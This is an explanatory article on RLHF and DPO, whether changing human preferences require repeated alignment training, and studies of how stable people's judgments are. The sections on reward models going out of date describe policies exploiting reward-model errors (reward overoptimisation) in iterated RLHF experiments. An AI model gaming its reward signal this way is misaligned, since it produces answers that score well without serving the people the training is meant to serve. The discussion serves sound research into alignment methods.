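# Continual versus one-shot alignment: whether changing human preferences require RLHF to be repeated

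## How training on human feedback works, and where it leaves out time

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. It learns to do this by predicting a vast quantity of writing, but after this training alone it makes a poor assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with only this training the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gave the right name but continued with text about governors, senators and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3, a model that had gone through RLHF and related training, named the president, gave the dates of the two terms and then stopped.

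Researchers first applied RLHF to language models around 2019, and OpenAI's ChatGPT made it famous. The human judgments used in the training come from particular people during a particular period, but the model stays in use afterward, and what people want from it may change. Some researchers have concluded that developers must repeat alignment training (training a model to behave as people intend) or continue it indefinitely. Assessing that conclusion requires knowing exactly what the training fits the model to and where in the procedure a change in preferences could enter.

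### The three stages

Most accounts of training on human feedback start with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgments.

The work began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the requests that users type), and the developers adjusted GPT-3 to make such answers more likely.

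Next, for each of some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the model had written. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a comparison, in which a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline. The rejected answer suggests saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

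From the pairs the developers train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, long before anyone had language models in mind, connects scores to comparisons:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

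The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero between the scores means an even split, and a large positive gap means that nearly everyone picks A. If a share p of judges prefers A, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the gap, so a score has no meaning by itself. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded comparisons most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

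Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats a preference as a probability, from a simple model of choice. The judge perceives each answer's true reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The model allows for a judge who wavers or two judges who differ, but it attributes all such variation to the error and treats the true reward as fixed.

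The reward models fit the contractors' preferences fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues found that two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. In a cross-check, reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their own training group with 72% accuracy and those of contractors outside it with 70%. This is evidence that the scores carry over from some people to others. The check varied only the people, so it provides no evidence that the scores carry over from one year to another.

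The last stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The model writes answers to further prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the answers with high scores. Unrestrained, this goes wrong. The reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it was trained on, and a hard enough search will turn up strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. "Policy" here means the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, written π(y | x), and the reference policy π_ref is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The objective is

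maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two policies differ. It is the average, over answers generated by the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability for each answer to the starting policy's. It is zero when the policies are identical. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the starting policy.

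This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The new policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. No one can compute this policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so in practice the algorithm approximates it. An answer that the reference policy never gives stays at zero probability, whatever its reward. When judges disagree, β determines how strongly the model favors the majority's choice. Suppose that 70% of judges prefer A to B, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, and that the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability. The trained model then gives A 70% of the time with β = 1, and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1.

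The procedure worked very well by its own measure. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Those preferences were also collected at a specific time.

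### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, known as DPO, by solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt and is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a probability of preferring A to B that contains nothing but the two policies, and developers can then train the language model on the comparisons directly, by minimising

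−log σ( β log[π(preferred | x) / π_ref(preferred | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] )

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the current model ranks wrongly. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the language model does not have to write new answers during training. In experiments on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as the standard algorithm. It spread quickly among developers of openly published models from late 2023, though Lambert judges that reinforcement learning still has the advantage despite its cost.

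The choice between DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model makes little difference to the question of changing preferences. Both minimise a Bradley-Terry loss and use the same reference policy, so they share any assumptions about time.

### Where a date would go

Both losses implicitly assume that preferences do not change over time. The reward r and the policy depend only on a prompt and an answer, the penalty compares two policies, and β is a constant, so neither loss depends on when anyone made a judgment. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Bradley-Terry model, standard RLHF and DPO all assume a fixed reward behind the comparisons, and so give a stale comparison as much weight as a fresh one. Lambert traces this assumption to the origins of reinforcement learning in games and control problems, where the reward is a stable feature of the environment.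 Human preferences, Lambert writes, "constantly drift".

In a made-up example, 70% of people at one time prefer answer A to answer B for some prompt, and some years later 40% do. A developer has the same number of comparisons from each period and trains on all of them. The last two columns show the policy that the optimal-policy formula gives, assuming the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 50% each.

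| Comparisons used | Share preferring A | Reward gap (A minus B) | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | over 99.9% |
| Later period | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 2% |
| Both, in equal amounts | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |

The pooled gap of 0.20 is wrong for both periods. It would be right if the population had always leaned slightly towards A. The loss cannot distinguish a reversal of opinion from a steady near-tie, because both produce the same undated pairs. Son and colleagues describe this as changes over time appearing as label noise. The changes are fitted as random error by the judges because no other part of the model can account for them.

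The low β makes this worse. A model trained on the pooled data with β = 0.1 gives answer A 88% of the time when 60% of people now prefer B. A modest amount of new data does not correct this, because with these shares the pooled gap turns negative only once the developer has more than twice as many new comparisons as old ones.

The prompt, however, is part of the input, and its wording can reveal its date, for instance by naming a recent event. A reward model could then learn different scores for old and new prompts, but only where the wording happens to differ. The example also assumes that preferences changed. A fall from 70% to 40% could instead come from hiring different contractors, and the undated formula would treat both cases the same way. Bradley-Terry has a dated version in which the reward also depends on time.

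### One-shot, iterated and continual alignment

**One-shot alignment** means fitting a model once to a fixed set of human judgments and then leaving it unchanged. In their survey *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe traditional RLHF as a single pass over a static dataset, where any update requires running the whole procedure again. *LifeAlign* (2025), which proposes a method for updating models repeatedly, also describes existing methods as aligning a model only once. This matches the mathematics above but describes practice less accurately. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the comparison and reinforcement stages "can be iterated continuously", and Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds. However, Ouyang and colleagues iterated because the model had changed and they wanted comparisons between answers from the current best version, not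 because people's preferences had changed.

**Iterated RLHF** means repeating the training at intervals on new and old judgments together. *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the upper bound against which to measure less demanding methods. It is demanding because the developer has to keep all the old data and, when preferences change, update the supervised model, the reward model and the policy. Training on new and old judgments together is the pooling shown in the table. The model learns to handle both old and new subjects if the new judgments concern new subjects, but if they contradict the old ones and the loss doesn't include dates, it learns the pooled 55%, which matches nobody's preferences.

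**Continual alignment** means updating an already aligned model on new judgments, with little or none of the old data, while keeping what should be kept. Zhang and colleagues set it out formally. Preference datasets D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on arrive in sequence. The policy for each round starts from the policy of the round before, which also serves as the reference, and the old datasets are mostly unavailable apart from a small stored portion. The optimal policy of round t is then

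π_t*(y | x) ∝ π_(t−1)(y | x) · exp(r_t(x, y) / β)

where r_t is the reward behind that round's comparisons. Since each round multiplies the result of the last, the reward gaps add up. Apply this to the example, with a first round on the earlier comparisons and a second on the later ones only. The gaps sum to 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44, and with β = 0.1 the model still gives answer A about 99% of the time, even though the second round used no old data whatever. The old preference survives inside the reference policy. That is the exact optimum, which real training need not reach, so it is a warning about the set-up more than a forecast.

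In practice, researchers in this area have mostly worried about the opposite outcome, *forgetting*, in which a model loses behaviour during later training that it learned earlier. They call forgetting catastrophic when it is sharp. The most direct remedy is *replay*, which mixes a stored sample of old data into the new training. Both involve a trade-off between stability, keeping what the model has learned, and plasticity, the capacity to learn something new, because whatever preserves old behaviour tends to interfere with learning new behaviour. Chen and colleagues write the general form of continual alignment as a loss on the current preferences plus a weighted penalty for departing from earlier aligned policies, with an optional term for stored memories. A developer sets the trade-off by choosing the weight on the penalty.

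Alignment is unusual because some of the old behaviour may be worth discarding. When people's idea of a courteous reply changes, a model should perhaps lose the old idea as it learns the new one, whereas a model that learns medicine should not lose its grammar. Chen and colleagues draw this contrast, noting that training on new knowledge usually treats old knowledge as facts to preserve, while in alignment the target itself changes. Zhang and colleagues adopt the formal goal of staying close to the optimal policy of every round so far, which suits preferences that accumulate much better than preferences that reverse.

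None of the three is a model that learns by itself during use. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, consider assistants that do, which remember past conversations and can keep adjusting their picture of the user. In their mathematical model, the assistant's estimate of a user's values moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the user's present values at every step, so older information gradually loses influence. An assistant can do something similar by keeping notes on one user, without any change to its parameters. In continual alignment, a developer collects judgments, decides which of them to train on, and changes the parameters for everyone who uses the model. *LifeAlign* treats adaptation during use as a complement to such updating, not a replacement, on the grounds that such adaptation does not preserve what a model has learned about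 alignment from one task to the next.

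## Why developers already repeat the training

Large developers have repeated RLHF for almost as long as they have used it to make assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did it. Hired workers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose the better of two answers at each turn. Anthropic used the first comparisons to train a policy and then had the workers chat with that policy. Each round, it added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy on the mixture. It did this roughly once a week for about five weeks, which yielded 22,000 new comparisons on top of some 96,000 earlier ones about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues called the procedure "iterated online RLHF" and proposed continuing it indefinitely.

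More data usually helps, so they also tested whether fresher comparisons helped with the amount of data held equal. They trained two policies with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the first phase, and the other was an even mixture from all phases, including the weekly updates. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

Meta adopted a similar routine. *Llama 2* (2023) records about 1.4 million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. Meta used these to train five successive versions of its chat model, each starting again from the base model. The third version learned only from the second's best answers and was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions, a simple form of replay. *The Llama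 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds, each with new comparisons and new example answers sampled from the latest models.

Meta ran all these rounds while developing a model for release. Fourteen weeks is a short time for people's tastes to change, and the finished model stayed the same after users downloaded it. In a later project, Meta kept updating a model after launch. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta made seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025, using conversations with real users. It aimed to increase engagement, meaning how many people use the characters and how much, which is not the same as what people would say they want.

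Lambert writes that modern recipes go well beyond Llama 2's five versions, but the companies behind the most complex models have not published full details. A diagram in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows a base model passing through many rounds of training. In each round, the model writes new answers, a reward model or another language model scores them, and the developer trains on the result. A round need not include any new human judgments. Without them, it can fit the model more closely to the judgments the developer already has, but it can't reveal that people have changed their minds.

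Some 2026 recipes also have fewer successive versions. Xiaomi introduced a method with MiMo-V2-Flash of training several specialist models in parallel, for example for different subjects, and then training one final model to imitate them all. Moonshot used nine specialists for Kimi K3, and DeepSeek used more than ten for V4. Lambert describes this as exchanging depth for breadth. Developers' methods still vary a good deal, so the number of training rounds is a poor measure of how often a developer consults people.

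### How a changing policy makes a reward model unreliable

The main technical reason for repeating RLHF is that the training changes the model whose answers the reward model has to score.

The reward model first learns to score answers from people's comparisons of the supervised model's answers. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that most of these answers are not very good. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common, until the policy writes answers that the supervised model would hardly ever have produced. The reward model was trained on few or no comparisons between such answers, so its scores for them contain larger errors. Some scores are too high and some too low, but the training favours the answers whose scores are too high.

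The formula for the optimal policy indicates how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the reward model's score is the true reward r plus an error ε. Then

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) · exp(ε(x, y) / β)

With β = 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its probability by exp(5), or about 150, relative to an equally good answer with a correct score.

Fresh comparisons between the current policy's answers reduce the reward model's errors on the kinds of answers the policy now gives. Training on the corrected scores then changes those answers again, so the next reward model needs fresh comparisons too. In principle, a developer could update the policy after every comparison. But *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that updating a large model is expensive, so developers collect a big batch first and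 work in rounds.

No step in this sequence requires the true reward r to change. Bai and colleagues demonstrated part of it by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and then training a policy against one of the reward models. Both models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. Both halves came from the same pool of comparisons, so a change in the workers' preferences is unlikely to explain the gap.

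*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) shows that repeating RLHF can help a great deal even when preferences do not change. A fixed reward model of 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and its choices were treated as the truth. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF on a language model of 410 million parameters, with far smaller reward models trained to predict those choices. After one round, the policy's true score collapsed and became negative once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and the policy still exploited the reward model's errors to some extent after the fourth. The models are tiny by current standards, and a simulated judge is more consistent than any group of people.

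Nie and colleagues measured how quickly a reward model goes out of date for a model in public use. At each of four dates in 2024, they trained a reward model on all the comparisons available by then, and they tested each one on the batches from all four dates. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model scored the annotators' preferred answer higher, so guessing would give 50%.

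| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September reward model lost most of its advantage over guessing in less than four weeks. The changing policy is unlikely to be the only cause, because users' prompts and the product's features were also changing. A reversal of annotators' preferences looks less likely. If they had begun to prefer what they used to reject, a reward model trained on all the data should have done badly on some batches, unless it could distinguish the batches by their wording. The December model did about equally well on all four batches.

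Nie and colleagues attribute this compatibility to keeping the guidelines for annotators nearly constant. This also limits what readers can learn about users from the figures, because annotators who follow the old guidelines keep applying the old standard even if users' preferences have changed.

Prompts go out of date too, since a prompt taken from the middle of a conversation includes the model's own earlier replies. In a test on users by Nie and colleagues, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations raised use per active user by 10.6% compared with training on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. Relying on reward model scores is risky, however. One reward model scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's about 71% of the time, well above the usual range, yet use per active user fell by 2.9%.

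Answers also become harder to judge as models improve. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted workers' choices with 74% accuracy for the original model's answers but 67% for later policies' answers. As Llama 2 improved, Meta's annotators rated more and more pairs of answers as nearly equal.

### New tasks, revised rules and changed preferences

A developer may also train again because the model needs to do something new, because the developer has revised the rules for its behaviour, or because people's preferences have changed. The old comparisons stay correct when the policy has moved or the task is new, but some become wrong when a rule or a preference changes. A developer knows when it has revised a rule but has to find out that preferences have changed.

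Developers say they repeat the training mainly because the model being trained changes. Bai and colleagues attribute the unreliable scores to a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring answers. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new version's answers, and recommends collecting comparisons with the latest version before each round of training.

New tasks are the next most common reason. Meta asked Llama 2's annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones that would teach the model new skills. For Llama 3, it made the prompts more complex after each round and concentrated on areas where the model lagged. Nie and colleagues changed the questions they asked annotators as the characters became able to generate images and as users ran into new failures.

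Nie and colleagues made only a minor change to their rules, adjusting the annotation guidelines after the twelfth version of the model overused emoji. Developers' revisions of their published rules for model behaviour are more significant.

None of these developers says it repeated the training because preferences had changed. Bai and colleagues mention the possibility in passing. The gaps between their models' ratings had narrowed since an earlier experiment. They thought a technical change was the main cause, but added that the workers' expectations might also have changed, because by then the workers were mostly talking to better models.

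The argument from changed preferences comes instead from researchers who propose alternatives to full retraining. In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) argue that a model should keep up with changes like those during COVID-19, when government policies and people's views both shifted between the first cases and the later stages of the pandemic. This example combines new facts and rules with new preferences, and only new preferences would require people to want something different in the same circumstances. Zhang and colleagues also present Anthropic's periodic retraining as a way of handling changing preferences, although Anthropic adopted it to repair the reward model. Their own experiment introduces a new task, in which a model first learns to summarise Reddit posts about relationships and then learns to summarise posts about other subjects.

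Preferences may still have changed during these rounds. Fresh comparisons reflect what annotators prefer at the time, whatever the developer's purpose in collecting them, so a developer could adapt a model to changed preferences without noticing the change. Old comparisons in the mixture and fixed guidelines would both slow this adaptation.

### Full retraining and incremental updating

Full retraining, the usual approach in iterated RLHF, trains an early version of the model again on all the preference comparisons. Incremental updating, used in continual alignment, continues training from the latest version. Zhang and colleagues call full retraining "often impracticable in most real-world scenarios", citing time, computation and data privacy. They are criticizing the procedure that Bai and colleagues described.

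Full retraining takes more computation than incremental updating. If each round adds a batch of equal size, ten rounds of full retraining put 55 batches through the reward model, compared with ten for incremental updating. Still, a single round was once quite manageable. For the largest Llama 2 model, each step of the reinforcement learning algorithm took about 330 seconds on Meta's hardware and a run needed 200 to 400 steps, or about 18 to 37 hours.

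Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that all training after the initial text prediction rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026. Repeating all of that training whenever preferences change would be very expensive even for these companies, but they probably don't need to. Much of the growth comes from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and this training doesn't need to be redone when tastes change. A developer can save a copy of the model from before the preference training and restart from there. Meta's character team did something similar, starting each version from the same Llama 3.1 checkpoint.

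Incremental updating takes less computation, but it can produce a worse model. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the most reliable procedure was to return to the supervised model every round and train the reward model on all comparisons. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy started to exploit the reward model's errors and did not recover, even when later reward models were better. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that an error from an early round remains in the policy that serves as the next round's reference, so errors accumulate as outdated preferences do. Prolonged training had also made the policy's answers less varied, which left later rounds with little to select from. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters worked better than continuing from its final policy. This method improved steadily, particularly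 with a larger reward model, but did not fully match returning to the supervised model.

Incremental updating doesn't reduce annotation costs either. Both approaches need people to judge the current model's answers, and full retraining reuses the old judgments at no extra cost. Wolf and colleagues found that reward models trained only on the latest comparisons did worse than those trained on both old and new ones. A developer who discards old comparisons that are still valid may therefore have to pay for more new ones.

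The remaining issue is access to the old data, which poses little difficulty for large developers. Anthropic mixed its new comparisons with the existing ones. Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on every comparison available at the time, although it used only the latest batches for DPO. Nie and colleagues kept adding to their own collection and also used data from Llama 3.1's training. These companies also release new models regularly. Meta published its accounts of Llama 2 and Llama 3 a year apart and collected new comparisons for each. Full retraining is ordinary practice for these companies, but how often it is worth the money remains an open question.

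The case for doing without old data is much stronger for a company that adapts somebody else's model. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who train an open chat model such as Vicuna for a special field, such as games, without access to the original training data. Meta released the parameters of its Llama models but not the comparisons used to train them. Anthropic is a partial exception because it published its helpfulness comparisons.

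A developer that trains on its users' conversations can face the same difficulty if it later has to delete some of them for privacy reasons. This is less of a problem with comparisons like those for Llama 2, where paid annotators wrote the prompts. Developers who lack the old comparisons cannot retrain on everything, however much computing power they have. They can collect new judgments, but they need some other way to preserve what the model learned from the old ones.

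## Whether people's preferences change or only their answers do

When new judgments contradict old ones, there are at least five possible explanations, and the comparisons look the same under all of them. A developer therefore can't tell from the comparisons alone whether people have changed their minds.

Part of any difference between a judge's earlier and later choices is random variation. A judge who finds two answers about equally good may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday. A person's preferences can also change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys philosophical discussion but wants direct advice after becoming a chief executive.

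Answers may also change because the developer asked different people. The Pew Research Center's (2026) chart of American views on abortion since 1995 combines other organisations' polls, Pew's own telephone surveys and, from 2019, its online panel, so a shift between two years may come from the change of sample. The facts may have changed too. When a new president takes office, people prefer an answer that gives the new name because they still want the correct one.

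Finally, the rules for judging may have changed. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, added a "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023 (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). From that day on, a visitor who disliked both answers could vote differently without having changed their opinion.

Presentation can matter as much as written rules. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compared visitors' votes on 265 stored answers, shown in two ways. The answers won 57% of their decisive votes when the text appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. A developer who switched to a faster annotation tool between two rounds could mistake an effect of this size for a large change in preferences.

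The COVID-19 example in Zhang and colleagues' *CPPO* shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. Suppose annotators compare two replies to someone who asks whether to visit an elderly relative. Early in the pandemic most prefer the reply that advises staying away, and three years later most prefer the one that advises going. By then the facts had changed, because far more people had immunity. Governments had lifted restrictions, so a guideline to favour replies that follow official advice would now favour the opposite reply. The developer might have hired annotators in a country with a milder epidemic. Some people had probably also come to accept more risk, and a few would have answered differently on another day.

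To isolate the changed views, the developer would have to ask the same people the same question under the same instructions, with the infection rate and the state of immunity stated in the prompt. Even then, the comparison would be imperfect, because people in 2023 knew how the pandemic had turned out.

The remedy depends on why the answers changed. If they vary at random, collecting more judgments of each pair reduces the effect, and those judgments needn't be recent. If the facts have changed, the model needs new information, which it can sometimes look up. If preferences have changed, the developer needs recent judgments.

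### Repeated choices about kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people the same questions several times within a couple of weeks. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, past drinking and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in a new order each time so that people would not recognise the repeats.

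The study began with 1,410 people. The analysis covers the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, of whom 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and the full series took a little over eight days. Because the people, the patients and the instructions stayed the same, a reversed answer had to come from random variation or from a change in the person.

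Keswani and colleagues measured two kinds of stability. The simpler one, response stability, uses only the six repeated comparisons:

response stability = times the participant gave their more frequent answer / times the comparison appeared

A participant who always chose the same patient scores 1, and an even split scores 0.5. On average, participants gave their less frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Someone who tossed a coin each time would give their less frequent answer about 38% of the time over ten appearances, because chance alone usually produces a majority. On the hardest comparisons, participants were roughly halfway between perfect consistency and coin-tossing.

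Keswani and colleagues found more reversals on comparisons that participants seemed to find difficult, and among participants who weighed more of the facts. This suggests to them that the reversals are more than random noise. But the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same pattern for a person whose preferences never change, because small errors can reverse a close choice. The link with difficulty is therefore little evidence that anyone's view changed.

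The other measure, model stability, concerns the way a participant decides. For each participant and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the 60 choices, giving each fact a weight. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same participant's choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated how often the predictions matched beyond what chance would produce:

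model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.7. Identical predictions score 1.

Sixty choices are not many for estimating eight weights, so someone with fixed preferences who answered a few questions carelessly would also get a somewhat different model each time. But a constant rate of carelessness shouldn't make sessions differ more when they are further apart in time. Sessions further apart did differ slightly more, with a rank correlation of −0.12 between model stability and elapsed time (0 means no relationship, and −1 means that stability always falls as time passes). This statistically significant result is some of the study's better evidence of real change, but elapsed time accounts for very little of the variation.

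Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable responses** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Unstable responses** | 55 people | 153 people |

The groups of 147 and 49 people, who answered the repeated comparisons consistently, came to rely more on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have got tired and taken a shortcut. The group of 55 varied in their answers to the repeated comparisons but kept weighing many facts in much the same way, which looks most like random variation around a settled view.

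The 153 are the hardest to interpret. The weights they gave to the facts changed a lot from session to session. Keswani and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.74) between this change and the session number, but their measure adds up the changes from all sessions so far, so it can only increase. This group also answered faster than the 55, which may mean they thought less about each choice.

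Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict the choices. A small neural network based on the Bradley-Terry formula, trained separately for each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 than for the 147. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups. Random variation in people's answers would produce such gaps by itself, because training can't make random choices predictable.

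Errors that grow after training are better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues trained a network on one session and tested it on the later ones. For the 153 participants, errors rose significantly over time after training on the first, third or fourth session, and the rise narrowly missed significance after training on the second. Using regression, they estimated that errors rose three or four percentage points over the rest of the study after training on the first session. But a network trained on the fourth session could only be tested on the fifth, which took people about 22 minutes. Errors that grow within 22 minutes suggest fatigue more than a new moral outlook, and fatigue could explain part of the growth in the other cases too.

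The study covers days, while the argument for repeated alignment concerns changes over months or years. The patients were hypothetical, and the participants were not the doctors who make such decisions. Keswani and colleagues also stress that choices alone do not show why someone changed. A participant who comes to rely on a single fact may have reached a considered judgment, which a model should follow, or may be answering out of tiredness and habit, which it should ignore. They therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

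Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected some reasons for unexpected ratings. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as how much they liked spicy food or taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Participants could explain any rating that differed from their own earlier forecast by two points or more.

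After 17.5% of the 470 events in the main analysis, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. With a one-point threshold the figure is 69.6%, but a one-point move could easily be random. The three-point threshold removes much of that noise, but it doesn't show that the event caused the remaining changes. Li and colleagues left cancelled events out of the estimate, although these would show how far ratings move when nothing happens. Their sample is unusual but useful here, since about 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, the kind of work that produces the comparisons for RLHF.

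### Repeated judgments of text and of models' answers

Few studies have asked the same people to judge the same language-model answers twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with their own earlier judgments. More than half of these concerned machine translation. Over a quarter did not make clear how much time passed between the two judgments, and most of the rest repeated the items within the same session, when people may remember their first answers.

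In their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 annotators label 200 items across four tasks, such as deciding whether a text was offensive, and label them again two weeks later. Annotators repeated their own earlier label 74.2% of the time, and two different annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. Even two people with identical opinions would agree only about as often as each agrees with themselves, so most of the disagreement between these annotators could be random variation. Both rates are probably lower than usual because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

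They also propose a way to recognise a change shared by a whole population. After such a change, annotators agree with one another but not with their own earlier answers. Their examples are possible shifts in values following the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements. Two weeks was too short to observe such a change. Their attempt to confirm the scheme's other categories also failed, partly because experts could not agree on which items were ambiguous and which were matters of opinion.

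The closest match to RLHF data is a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two answers to a question they had earlier asked ChatGPT. One of the answers drew on personal information about them. Ten people came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called an answer "much" better and 59% where they had called it "slightly" better. A switch to "about the same" counted as a disagreement.

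This is close to the result for the hardest kidney choices, although the figures look different. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time gives different answers on two occasions 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, and the same answer 68% of the time. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Still, a developer who sees about a third of individual choices reverse after a few days has no reason yet to suspect that preferences have changed.

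People can be more consistent when judging other features of the same kind of text. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that annotators were highly consistent when they re-rated the similarity of two model answers after a delay, with the answers in reverse order. Judging similarity is different from having a preference, however, because someone may see clearly how two answers differ without caring much which one they get.

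Votes from Chatbot Arena cover a longer period. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

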